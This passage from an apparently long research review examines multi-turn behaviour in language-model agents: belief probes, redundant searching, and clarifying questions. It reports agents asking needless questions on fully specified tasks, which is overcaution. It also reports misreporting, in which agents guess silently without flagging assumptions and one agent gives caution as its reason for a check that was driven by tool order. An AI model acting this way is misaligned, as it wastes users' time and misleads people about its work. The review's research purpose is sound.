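
Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, used the same model as the matched-prefix experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a very similar probe. The probe's input was the last layer's hidden state, averaged over the answer. Tran trained the probe to predict whether the model's first answer to a trivia question was correct, then kept it fixed while the user sent a follow-up message and the model answered again.

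When the user asked again and the model repeated a wrong answer, the probe's score rose on 79 of 80 questions. Truth can't explain this, since the answer was no more correct the second time. Agreement with the prefix can't explain all the results either, because the score also rose when the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one and fell when it switched from right to wrong. Both switches contradicted the model's earlier answer, usually to adopt one the user had just supplied, so they fit the conversation about equally well. The probe seems to respond to both persistence and correctness. The pattern held in this model on questions outside the probe's training data, and results from Llama-3-8B gave it some support, but it did not hold on such questions in four other models. The choice of Qwen2.5-7B may therefore have affected what Kim and colleagues found.

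Kim and colleagues' choice of layer may have mattered too. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured the direction from a model's hidden states just before a false completion to those just before a true one, and how far context rotated that direction. Context that contradicted what the model had learned rotated it further than context that agreed, and in three of the four models the angle grew again in the later layers. Probes that read only the last layers, as Kim and colleagues' did, could therefore be especially affected by such conflicts. Reading an earlier layer might not have helped, though, because the reversals in Gemma began at the layer where factuality first became reliably readable and persisted through the later layers.

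They found that hidden-state probes became less accurate when the error was further back, but some of that decline may come from the format of the input rather than from the model gradually forming a belief that fits the error. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports that lie-detecting probes transferred well between short conversations that ended on a lie, but poorly to longer ones in which the lie came earlier. Adding the same fixed phrase to the end of every conversation improved the transfer significantly.

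### One belief with two answers

The hypothesis refers to "belief" as though a model had a single belief that each turn either fits or doesn't. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested this idea with coin tosses, for which probability theory gives an exact standard. An ideal observer who initially considers every possible bias equally likely, then sees $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, should predict heads with probability

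$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

Four heads in 8 tosses and 32 heads in 64 both lead to a predicted probability of heads of 0.5. But if the next 16 tosses contain only 4 heads, the first prediction falls to 9/26, or about 0.35, while the second falls only to 37/82, or about 0.45. Li and colleagues call the current prediction the belief's content. They call the number of new observations it counts for the belief's weight.

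Two readouts measured how often the model expected heads. One was the probability it gave to heads as the next outcome in the sequence, and the other was its answer when asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses. An ideal observer would give the same figure both times, but the smaller models often did not. When Llama 3.1 8B was given a list of 64 tosses, its next-outcome probability followed the share of heads with a slope of 0.74, where 1 means following it exactly. When the prompt instead reported someone's estimate of the rate, the slope was 0.01. Explicit estimates showed the opposite pattern. Across the three smaller models, their slopes were at least 0.5 for a reported rate but only 0.02 to 0.32 for a list of 64 tosses. The two readouts agreed more closely in larger models.

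Larger models did not weigh the evidence more accurately. Across nine models with up to 397 billion parameters, the models gave 64 earlier observations the weight of 20 to 53 new ones when the prompt listed them, and of 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. Three models were also tested with reasoning, and after writing out the counts, they gave the 64 observations the weight of 58 to 67 new ones whether the prompt listed them or gave only the totals. Li and colleagues propose that models hold an answer without the evidence behind it and recover its weight by rereading the text.

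If agents work similarly, one that has misread the fare might act as though it were 202 dollars but still say 220 when asked directly. Whether a turn agrees with the model's belief would then depend on how one measures the belief. The proposal also makes it less plausible that a model comes to believe an error simply because several turns have passed. If a model reconstructs its belief from the text each time, an old error should gain influence mainly when later turns repeat or build on it, and the unmodified turns in the matched prefixes did neither. But coin tosses are much simpler than agent runs, so this is only suggestive.

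### Consistency as the context grows

*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) uses "belief consistency" in a different sense, to mean that a model's belief before a passage of reasoning is consistent with its belief afterwards. Ordinary test questions don't separate this from ability, since a model may change its answer because it can't solve the problem. The researchers therefore designed multiple-choice questions on which any option counts as correct, and tested whether the model stayed consistent with its choice. Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did, but it also increased logical failures in their reasoning.

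Consistency can also develop within a single context. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. Let $\theta_n$ be the probabilities it assigns to the options after $n$ answers. For a coherent predictor, answers it generates itself should not shift these probabilities in any predictable direction:

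$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_{n+k} \mid A_1, \dots, A_n] = \theta_n.$$

If the model gives option B a 30% probability now, its probability for B several answers later should also average 30% across the possible sequences of answers. In the experiment, this average drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently sampled answers in the prompt largely removed the drift. The model's early answers therefore changed its later ones, even though they contained no new information about the question.

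*From Drift to Coherence* acknowledges that a stable average is necessary for coherence but not sufficient. A stable average also doesn't show whether the model gets stuck on its early answers within a single run. In the repeated-answer experiment, half the runs could get stuck on A and half on B while the average stayed at 50% for each. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) finds that carryover between turns correlates strongly with how similar consecutive hidden states are.

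## Redundant retrieval by models with search tools

Search tools make some unproductive turns easy to count, since researchers can give a model a search engine and measure how often its searches don't help. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) did this in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, using 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable.

Some of the unanswerable questions ask about the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others rest on a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay, or leave out necessary information, such as what the capital of Georgia is (the country or the US state). The model should abstain on all of these, which can mean admitting that nobody knows, correcting the premise or asking which Georgia the user means. Xie and colleagues paired these with answerable questions of similar content and length, such as how many cubs a tiger has,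 so that a model couldn't recognize an unanswerable question by its subject or style.

They tested nine models, from small versions of Llama and Hermes to Kimi-K2 and OpenAI's o4-mini, with and without Wikipedia search, allowing up to ten searches per question. With search, average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but correct abstention fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. Across the other eight, correct abstention fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%.

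Search results can lead a model to answer a question when it would otherwise have abstained. When asked for the coordinates of Atlantis, Kimi-K2 without search explained that none exist. After one search, it gave the coordinates of a rock formation in Mauritania. Six of the models abstained 16–20% of the time when the retrieved documents only supported an answer, and 89–99% of the time when they only indicated that there was none. The replies mostly fit what the search had added to the prefix. But Xie and colleagues didn't assign the documents at random, and searches on questions that are easier to recognize as unanswerable may also return more documents indicating that there is no answer.

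### The cost of a correct response

To measure waste, Xie and colleagues calculate tokens per correct response. If a model writes $g$ tokens, reads $x$ tokens and makes $s$ searches, the question costs

$$g + 0.25x + 500s.$$

The weights reflect typical prices. The final figure is the total cost of all questions divided by the number of correct responses, including correct abstentions.

Suppose a model correctly answers the question about tiger cubs from memory, reading 80 tokens and writing 100. This counts as 100 + 20 = 120 tokens. On the question about tiger eggs, it searches twice, reads 1,200 tokens, writes 200 and wrongly gives a number. This counts as 200 + 300 + 1,000 = 1,500 tokens, so the total is 1,620 tokens for one correct response. If the model had immediately corrected the premise of the second question, using another 120 tokens, the average would have been 240 / 2 = 120 tokens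 per correct response.

Extra searches raise this figure, but so do longer reasoning, longer input and wrong answers. A higher figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model searched more.

### Searches beyond what sufficed

Xie and colleagues also counted surplus searches directly. For each question a model had answered correctly, they stopped its run after progressively fewer searches and made it answer at each point. They took the smallest number of searches that still produced a correct answer as the number needed. On average, six models made 0.620 searches per question when 0.364 would have been enough. That is 70% more than needed, or about one surplus search for every four questions.

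This count leaves out every question the model got wrong, although some of the worst waste occurs on those questions. For most of the models, answering a question that had no answer used more resources than any other outcome.

It also relies on hindsight. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of recalling an obscure capital correctly. Searching is sensible, but half the time the shortened run will produce the right capital without a search, so the search will count as surplus. The figure of 0.364 is therefore lower than a careful model would need, because the model can't predict which of its guesses will be correct.

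### More searches, more reasoning and worse documents

In another experiment, Xie and colleagues varied the number of searches o4-mini could make from 0 to 19. The accuracy below is the average of its accuracy on answerable questions and its abstention rate on unanswerable ones.

| Searches allowed | Accuracy | Tokens per correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.40% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.85% | 3,527 |
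| 3 | 60.85% | 4,661 |
| 7 | 60.70% | 6,510 |
| 19 | 60.05% | 9,120 |

Raising the limit from 3 to 19 searches almost doubled the tokens used per correct response without improving overall results. Accuracy on answerable questions levelled off at about seven searches, while abstention fell from 52.3% with no search to 46.3% with up to 19. These token counts aren't comparable with o4-mini's figure of about 1,020 in the main experiment, because this experiment used OpenAI's own search tool.

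Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort nearly tripled the tokens it used per correct response, from 517 to 1,492. Accuracy on answerable questions rose by half a percentage point, and abstention fell by 1.2 points, or about seven questions. Reasoning itself uses tokens, so the increase doesn't show that the model searched more. *DeepStress* (2026) provides better evidence because it counted searches, and its GPT-based agents searched much more at high reasoning effort.

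Xie and colleagues also replaced Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web text. Average token use rose 3.6-fold, from 733 to 2,607, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by only about one point and abstention hardly changed. In *DeepStress*, worse documents also generally led the GPT-based agents to search more. Trying again after a bad result is often reasonable, so these extra searches are weaker evidence of a fault than searching to answer a question with a false premise, such as how many eggs a tiger lays.

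### The same last question after different histories

The earlier conversations each contained one question. Xie and colleagues then built conversations of one to nine questions for GPT-4o-mini. They kept the last question fixed and made the earlier ones all answerable, all unanswerable or a random mixture of the two.

As the conversation grew longer, the model's abstention on the last question declined if the earlier questions were answerable, and declined less if they were a mixture of answerable and unanswerable ones. If they were all unanswerable, abstention held steady or improved slightly. Those conversations grew just as long, so length alone can't explain the decline, and the content of the earlier turns must have made the difference.

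The cost per correct response rose with length in all three cases. Xie and colleagues describe this as a snowball effect, in which search patterns carry over from earlier turns. But the cost includes reading the earlier turns, so it would rise even if the number of searches stayed the same. Where abstention declined, there were also fewer correct responses, which raised the cost of each one. The test is therefore better evidence that history affects abstention than that it affects searching.

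The effect is a kind of carryover, but not quite belief-consistency, because correct answers about tigers and football neither support nor contradict any claim about Georgia's capital. The model seems to carry over the practice of answering, or an expectation that this user's questions have answers. That expectation is reasonable, since someone whose last eight questions had answers will probably ask a ninth that has one too. But a model that takes this into account will do worse on the exceptions, which are what this test measures.

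One remedy that Xie and colleagues tried also shows the influence of earlier examples. Telling GPT-4o-mini that a question might be unanswerable raised its abstention from 47.6% to 53.2%. Adding five worked examples, three of them ending in "I don't know", raised it to 67.1% but somewhat reduced accuracy on answerable questions. These examples were also mixed, but they increased abstention, whereas the mixed histories reduced it. This may be because the examples all showed correct responses, while the model's own replies to unanswerable questions would often have been wrong.

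### Searching without a history

Consistency with earlier turns can't explain a needless search at the very start of a conversation. In the single-question tests, only the instructions and the question came before the first search. A second search on the same question could be partly due to the first, since models do copy their own earlier actions. But the models averaged less than one search per question, so many of the surplus searches were probably first searches. Sun and colleagues found the same tendency on 750 separate tasks that most models can reliably solve without tools, on which Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls.

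Details of the prompt can also trigger needless checks. In a follow-up to the door experiment, Yin gave the agent two working keys and varied only the order of the tools in its menu. The agent inspected a key before opening the door in 9 of 12 sessions when the inspection tool was listed first, and in 1 of 12 when the opening tool was first. When Yin later asked the agent about some of these runs, its answers gave caution as the reason for checking and did not mention the menu.

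The multi-turn result shows that history can add to the problem. Something else must produce the needless searches that occur without any history.

### How often newer agents search in vain

GPT-4o-mini (2024) and o4-mini (2025) are far from the current frontier. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) tested six newer agents, including Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The agents answered 830 difficult questions by searching a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators had marked which documents were relevant to each question, so Liu and Zhu could check what every search contributed.

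Between 77.5% and 93.6% of searches turned up no new relevant document. Most of these found nothing relevant at all (50–70% of all searches), so they weren't redundant in the ordinary sense. Another 20–29% of all searches returned only relevant documents that the agent had already found. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones. Liu and Zhu call much of this extra searching "rational continuation under failed retrieval", meaning that the agent keeps looking because it lacks the answer.

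However, even after a search had returned a document with enough information to work out the answer, 57.9–74.0% of later searches added nothing new. This is closer to looking for something the agent already has, although each search showed only an excerpt, and the agent may not have recognized what it had found. Searching more also did not necessarily mean higher accuracy. The most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, made a median of 14 searches, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, made 33.

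Other measurements give very different rates because they use different definitions of redundancy. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) used a language model to check whether consecutive queries about the same item were effectively the same search. *CARE-PO* (2026) used a judge to decide which tool calls by a nine-billion-parameter model could be deleted or merged with a neighbouring call.

| Measurement | What counts | Rate |
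|---|---|---|
| Liu and Zhu | A query nearly identical in wording to the previous one | 0–5.0% |
| *Lost in Delegation* | A follow-up query that amounts to the same search | 9% |
| *CARE-PO* | A call that could be deleted or merged | 61.0% |
| Liu and Zhu | A search that finds no new relevant document | 77.5–93.6% |

Literal repetition is therefore fairly rare in these agents. More often, they change the query without addressing what went wrong. In one example from *Lost in Delegation*, Claude searched for the release year of something called "Desertion", then added "book film movie" and four possible years to the query.

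### Redundancy that the agent could have foreseen

*LAMB*, an October 2026 study of agent memory that judges redundancy without hindsight, sorts redundant actions into five categories.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Re-observation | Looking again in a cupboard already found to be empty |
| Unnecessary search | Opening more drawers after finding the mug |
| Unnecessary manipulation | Removing the mug from where it belongs |
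| Failed retry | Trying a locked door again without getting the key |
| Repeated operation | Heating food that is already hot |

In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, nearly half the actions of an off-the-shelf Qwen3-8B were redundant, although the model had access to its full history. The rate was 34.1% for PABU, an agent that keeps a written summary of its progress, and 16.4% for the study's own system, which compresses the history into a fixed set of vectors. The developers had trained both of these systems on such tasks, so comparing them with Qwen3-8B doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

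Failed retries alone made up 20.06% of PABU's actions. *LAMB* attributes such retries to written summaries, which tend to record an action but not whether it failed or why. If that is right, the agent repeats itself because its prefix has lost information, not because it follows the prefix too closely.

An agent can have a low redundancy rate because it stops before finishing the task. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, only 4.66% of PABU's actions were redundant, compared with 9.45% for the vector-based system. But PABU completed 61.5% of the tasks, while the other system completed 83.5%. According to *LAMB*, PABU's runs on complex tasks ended early, before the stage when redundant actions usually accumulate.

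### Rewards for final answers only

One explanation for needless calls that doesn't involve history is training on task success alone. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, express the choice between using a tool and answering from memory as a comparison of benefit and cost. A call is worthwhile only if

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{tool}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{memory}) > \frac{\lambda}{R}\,\Delta C,$$

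where $R$ is the reward for a correct answer, $\Delta C$ is the extra cost of the call and $\lambda$ is how much weight training gives to cost. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a call costs 0.05, the call has to raise the chance of success by more than five percentage points. When training ignores cost, $\lambda$ is zero, and any improvement at all justifies a call.

Tool use does grow under this kind of training. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent with a reward for correct answers only. By about step 50, it searched on nearly every question. The share of searches it made after already finding sufficient evidence rose to about half. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a Python tool, and its tool calls per problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8.

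Still, the inequality better explains calls that help slightly than calls that don't help at all. A useless call adds no reward, and a harmful one should reduce reward on average. Yet on easy arithmetic problems, giving Gemini 3 Pro access to Python lowered its accuracy from 98.0% to 86.5%. Part of this drop may be an artefact, since Zeng and colleagues used the unaided scores to decide which problems were easy. Outcome-only rewards could produce useless or harmful calls only if a model learned to call tools on hard problems and then applied the habit to easy ones.

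These rewards are also unlikely to fully explain redundant retrieval. On easy problems, models trained this way averaged 1.42 calls, but general-purpose open models still averaged 0.86, though their developers may have used similar training.

### Poor knowledge of one's own limits

Another possibility is that models misjudge what they can do without tools. To test this, Zeng and colleagues had models attempt each problem 1,024 times without tools, then compared the success rate with the number of tool calls the models made when they had tools. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved more than 90% of the time without tools, and often made none on problems it almost never solved that way.

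The needless calls don't prove that the model misjudged itself, because even a model with perfect self-knowledge might as well double-check an answer that is 95% certain if calls carry no penalty. The missing calls are better evidence of misjudgment, since a model that sees no penalty in calling has every reason to do so when it is likely to fail. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) likewise finds that GPT-5.5 both makes unnecessary calls and misses useful ones.

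Zeng and colleagues reduced tool use by training models to prefer correct runs with few calls over runs with many. Calls fell by 22.7% in Qwen3-8B and by 82.8% in a 32-billion-parameter model, and accuracy improved. They interpret this as correcting the models' view of their own knowledge. But the same training teaches a model that calls are undesirable, so the result fits the reward explanation just as well.

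Models may also have the information they need but not act on it. Sun and colleagues used their probe for tool need to choose the first sentence of the model's reply, either "I can solve this directly without using a tool" or one stating that it needed a tool, and the model wrote the rest. Tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%. If models tend to continue in line with what they have already written, this remedy makes use of that tendency.

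### Making needless searches costly

If models search redundantly partly because searches carry no penalty, adding one should help, but its design matters. When Tang and colleagues applied a fixed penalty to searches, the agent stopped making necessary searches too, and training collapsed at around step 250. Their alternative first trains the agent on accuracy alone, then has it attempt each question with and without search. If the agent can reliably answer without searching, every search is penalized. If it succeeds only with search, the penalty applies only to searches beyond the fewest that any successful attempt needed. For example, if one attempt succeeded with a single search, an equally correct attempt with three searches is penalized for two. Incorrect answers incur no search penalty, so the agent can't gain by guessing quickly and getting the question wrong.

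On seven sets of questions, a seven-billion-parameter model with this training averaged 0.97 searches per question and 48.7% accuracy. The most accurate competing method reached 49.8% with 2.19 searches. Searches made after the model already had sufficient evidence made up 6.3% of the total, compared with 14.8–24.3% for the other methods.

A fixed penalty per call can also work. Zeng and colleagues penalized each call by 0.05. Their seven-billion-parameter model made two-thirds fewer calls and lost about one point of accuracy, while the 32-billion-parameter model made 60.7% fewer calls and became slightly more accurate. Like the other successful scheme, theirs penalized calls only when the final answer was correct, and only after the model had learned to use its tools, which may be why neither collapsed.

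Even then, the model that Tang and colleagues trained searched on 45.9% of the questions it could answer from memory. Not all of those searches were mistakes. As in the count by Xie and colleagues, a question can qualify as answerable from memory because the model guessed correctly, and the model could not have known beforehand that its guess would be right.

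## Unnecessary clarifying questions on fully specified tasks

A needless search mostly wastes computing time, but a needless question also interrupts the user. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) tested when agents choose to ask by giving them 112 data-science tasks in two versions, one complete and one missing a piece of information the agent needed.

### The same task with and without a gap

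In 51 of the pairs, the ambiguous version didn't specify what to predict. For example, in one clear task the agent has to predict the number of bikes rented each hour, recorded in a column called "count". For the ambiguous version, Stoisser and colleagues renamed that column "val_1", added an invented column "val_2" with the same distribution of values, and asked the agent to predict "value".

In the other 61 pairs, the ambiguous version leaves out how the predictions will be scored. For example, the original version of a task about spotting cacti in aerial photographs specifies AUROC, but the ambiguous version mentions only "a standard evaluation procedure", so the agent doesn't know whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no answers.

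The agents ran on five models, from the small GPT-5.4 Nano to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Before building anything, each agent could look through the data and then ask one short question or write "NONE". Claude Haiku 4.6 answered truthfully, but only what the agent had literally asked. Under a permissive instruction, the agent was free to ask or decline. Under a conservative one, it was supposed to ask only if it could not solve the task from the prompt and data, and unnecessary questions were penalized. Neither version contained a planted error, so asking a question on a clear task is similar to asking a needless question after a clean prefix.

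### How often the agents asked

The table gives the percentage of tasks on which each agent asked a question.

| Missing from the ambiguous version | Model | Permissive, clear | Permissive, ambiguous | Conservative, clear | Conservative, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Gemini 3 Flash | 88 | 98 | 2 | 96 |
| Target | GPT-5.4 Nano | 98 | 100 | 8 | 51 |
| Target | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 67 |
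| Target | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 98 | 0 | 94 |
| Target | GPT-5.4 | 65 | 94 | 4 | 33 |
| Scoring rule | Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 95 | 5 | 16 |
| Scoring rule | GPT-5.4 Nano | 87 | 79 | 5 | 0 |
| Scoring rule | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Scoring rule | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33 | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Scoring rule | GPT-5.4 | 87 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Under the permissive instruction, the agents asked clarifying questions on at least a third of the clear tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 asked on all of them. The conservative instruction nearly eliminated these questions, but it also suppressed many that the agents needed to ask. For example, both GPT-5.4 models stopped asking altogether on tasks where the scoring rule was missing.

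Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the ideal under the conservative instruction. It asked a clarifying question on 94% of the tasks with a missing target and on none of the clear versions. With only 51 tasks, a count of zero is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%, but the difference between the two rates is still very large. Gemini 3 Flash did about as well on the target tasks but asked on only 16% of the tasks without a scoring rule.

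### What the needless questions contained

Stoisser and colleagues had a language model classify the questions that agents asked on clear tasks under the permissive instruction. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked about style preferences on 88% of the clear target tasks. Gemini 3 Flash asked for something out of scope, such as advice on how to build the model, on 85% of the clear scoring tasks. Averaged over the ten combinations of model and task set, about half the needless questions concerned style, 42% were out of scope, and about 7% restated information the agent already had.

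In the fare example, the agent asks which class the user wants although the user had already requested economy. Questions that the request already answered were the least common kind here. Most of the others raised a new topic that didn't matter to the task. Questions about taste might also reflect deference to the user.

The set-up probably encouraged some of these questions. Under the permissive instruction, the agent could ask a question without penalty, and a person allowed one such question might also use it on something minor. The rates therefore don't show how often these agents would interrupt a user uninvited.

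Claude Haiku 4.5 asked for clarification on every target task, clear or ambiguous, but what it asked did depend on what was missing. On the ambiguous tasks, it predicted the right column in 88% of runs, compared with 26% when it couldn't ask. Claude Haiku 4.6 named the right column only in reply to a question about it, so most of Claude Haiku 4.5's questions on these tasks must have been about the target.

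### Guessing without telling the user

When they couldn't ask questions, the five agents submitted predictions for the wrong target on 39–63% of the ambiguous target tasks. This is unsurprising, since a blind choice between two equally plausible columns would be wrong about half the time. But the agents failed in another way: they rarely told the user they were guessing. At most 4% of any agent's final answers presented its choice as an assumption the user could correct.

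Gemini 3 Flash explicitly noted the ambiguity in its reasoning or code in 64% of its runs on these tasks, but it never invited the user to correct its choice. When the scoring rule was missing, no agent explicitly noted the omission in any run.

On the bike-rental task, Gemini 3 Flash decided that the two columns were rentals by casual and registered riders, added them together and predicted the total. Its score fell from 0.937 on the clear version to 0.692. This interpretation was coherent and fit what the agent could see, but nothing in the task supported it.

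*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found a similar gap between noticing and asking in ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It tested them on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models often recognized 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the question, the models asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time. Adding relevant passages made clarifying questions even rarer.

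However, most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. A model that always said "ambiguous" would score 100% on the ambiguous questions even if it couldn't tell them from clear ones. The 60–80% therefore partly reflects a tendency to say "ambiguous" when someone raises the possibility.

### Questions after nothing is missing

In a longer conversation, a model can also keep asking questions after it has everything it needs. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, measured this with the AskBench benchmark. They took 400 questions from existing tests, including medical exams, and had a language model remove details that the answer depended on and list what it had removed. The tested model had three turns and had to answer in the last one. Another language model played the user and revealed only what the tested model asked for.

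Zhao and colleagues then counted the dialogues in which the model asked another question after getting every detail on the list. This is the closest available measure of needless questions after a clean exchange.

| Model | Obtained every missing detail | Asked a needless question afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.4% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to ask for missing details | 67.9% | 3.0% |
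| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to correct users' false claims | 80.7% | 14.1% |

The models without the extra training seldom obtained every detail, so they had few chances to ask a needless question afterwards. But having more chances doesn't fully explain the higher rates after training. Dividing the last column by the one before it gives roughly 1%, 4% and 17% for the three versions of Qwen, although the first figure is based on about one dialogue.

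The reward may have taught the trained models to ask unnecessary questions. On any turn before the last, a question about at least one missing detail earned 0.8 or 1 point, a question about none of them lost 0.8, and an answer lost 2. As written, the rule penalizes an early answer even when nothing is missing, so a model would lose fewer points by asking a needless question than by answering.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the models on a few fully specified tasks from another benchmark. The original Qwen model always responded directly, while the two trained versions asked a question on 37.5% and 50% of the tasks. All the reported rates are multiples of one eighth, so there may have been only eight such tasks.

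### A shifting threshold for asking

These results suggest that an agent asks when a question seems worth more than it costs. Let $v$ be the agent's estimate of how much its best available question would help, and let $c$ be a threshold that reflects the apparent cost of asking. The agent asks when

$$v > c.$$

Raising $c$ can then reduce the rates of asking on clear and ambiguous tasks, but can't increase either rate. This matches the Ambig-DS results, where the conservative instruction lowered both rates for every model on both sets of tasks.

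The drop in each question rate shows how well the agent's estimates distinguish useful questions from needless ones. On the target tasks, the conservative instruction cut Gemini 3 Flash's question rate from 88% to 2% on the clear versions but only from 98% to 96% on the ambiguous ones. The model apparently assigned higher values to nearly all questions about a missing target than to nearly all needless ones. For GPT-5.4 and the scoring rule, both rates fell to zero, so the higher threshold removed both useful and needless questions.

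The conservative instruction, however, both discouraged questions and specified when they were justified, so it may also have changed the agents' estimates of $v$. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) more directly varied how much a question would seem to burden the user. They removed details from 100 tool-use tasks and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempt each one three times. It asked 266 questions when its instructions described a user waiting to help in a live session, and 124 when they described a very busy one. Being able to ask raised the share of intermediate goals it achieved by 25.6 percentage points with the waiting user but only 16.7 with the busy one, so some of the questions it didn't ask the busy user would have been useful.

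The agent also took the value of the information into account. It asked 0.99 questions per attempt when the user was waiting and the missing detail was critical, compared with 0.22 when the user was busy and the agent could infer the detail.

GPT-5.2 distinguished less clearly between critical and inferable details. On simulated office tasks, it asked for clarification in 74% of attempts when the missing detail was critical and in 58% when agents could infer it. Prompting it to plan explicitly before acting raised the rate for inferable details to 88% but barely changed the rate for critical ones, which was 77%. The increase for inferable details is less certain because only 15 tasks had them.

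### The same models in different set-ups

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave three models a tool for asking the user and counted how many sessions contained a question. Their tasks came from the office simulation that Pu and colleagues had used. The two studies ranked the models in the same order but found very different rates of asking.

| Model | Gulati and colleagues | Pu and colleagues |
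|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 32% |

All of these tasks had information removed, so a high rate of questions is not in itself a sign of over-asking. Gulati and colleagues nevertheless call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier". Some of its questions were probably unnecessary, because agents could complete some of the tasks without the missing information, but we can't tell how many from the 52% figure.

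Gemini 3 Flash never asked a clarifying question in these sessions, although every task lacked something. In Ambig-DS, under the permissive instruction, it asked on 88% of the clear target tasks. The tasks differed as well as the instructions, but a single rate of needless questions can't describe this model.

A question can also be useless because it comes too late. In a separate experiment, Gulati and colleagues supplied the missing information at fixed points in a run. When the goal was unclear, agents that received the information a tenth of the way through succeeded at least once in three attempts on 78% of tool-use tasks, close to the 80% with complete instructions. Agents that received it 70% of the way through did so on only 39%, about the same as agents that never received it. In the office sessions, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet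 4.5 halfway through.

### Why coherence explains less

A pull towards coherence doesn't predict these differences. On a clear task, asking about style and starting work both fit the prefix, so fit alone doesn't determine which one the agent will choose. If an offer of a question makes asking the natural next turn because the instructions are part of the prefix, then following any instruction would count as a pull towards coherence. That account also wouldn't explain why, under the same conservative instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked on 94% of the ambiguous target tasks and none of the clear ones.

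The threshold explanation is also incomplete. Changing the threshold can't help an agent that doesn't notice missing information, as seems to have happened with the scoring rule. GPT-5.4 Nano asked slightly more often on the clear scoring tasks than on the ambiguous ones, so its estimates of $v$ seem to have been nearly useless there. Stoisser and colleagues likewise conclude that the agents can't reliably detect when they need to ask, and that neither instruction makes up for this.

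The evidence still favours a threshold combined with unreliable estimates of a question's value, because that explains both the needless questions and the guesses made without asking. The conversation history could also have an effect, since none of these experiments, unlike Yin's door experiment, changed only the earlier turns.

### What training rewards

Su and Cardie propose that training teaches models to guess silently. Around 2022, it became standard to train assistants by having human annotators rate a model's responses and making highly rated responses more likely. If annotators prefer direct answers, a model will learn not to ask even when it detects an ambiguity. Su and Cardie did not test this explanation on preference data, and the models they studied are no longer current, so the explanation is best read as a hypothesis about earlier training.

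Such a preference would explain a high threshold by default, but not why agents ask so many needless questions when given the chance. That depends partly on whether the reward distinguishes useful questions from needless ones. The AskBench training shows how a reward for asking can produce too many questions.

Ratings of a whole conversation might favour questions instead. In an experiment in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), people who had answered clarifying questions rated their satisfaction with the assistant at 5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for people who had received answers directly. Participants gave these ratings before learning that two of the three answers each person received contained a deliberate mistake.

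### Clarifying questions and users' scrutiny

The experiment tested whether clarifying questions change how carefully people check an answer. Each of the 180 participants used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. The faulty answers broke a requirement in the written brief, such as recommending a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the brief required installation within a week.

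Participants who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They also accepted more of the correct answers (76% compared with 61%) and spent less time reading. They named the mistake in 30% of the faulty answers, compared with 38% in the other group, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Participants who answered questions named the mistake 23% of the time when it concerned a topic the assistant had asked about and 37% of the time when it concerned another topic, a significant difference. Someone who had just told the assistant that they wanted to install the lock themselves may have considered installation settled and not checked the delivery date.

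The questions may not be the only cause, because the assistant's answer followed the participant's stated preference on the topics it had asked about, but a randomly chosen preference on the remaining topic. People may look less critically at a recommendation that suits them, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate this effect from that of the questions. Needless questions might reassure users in the same way without improving the answer, but the experiment used only relevant questions, which participants rated about 8 out of 10 for usefulness.

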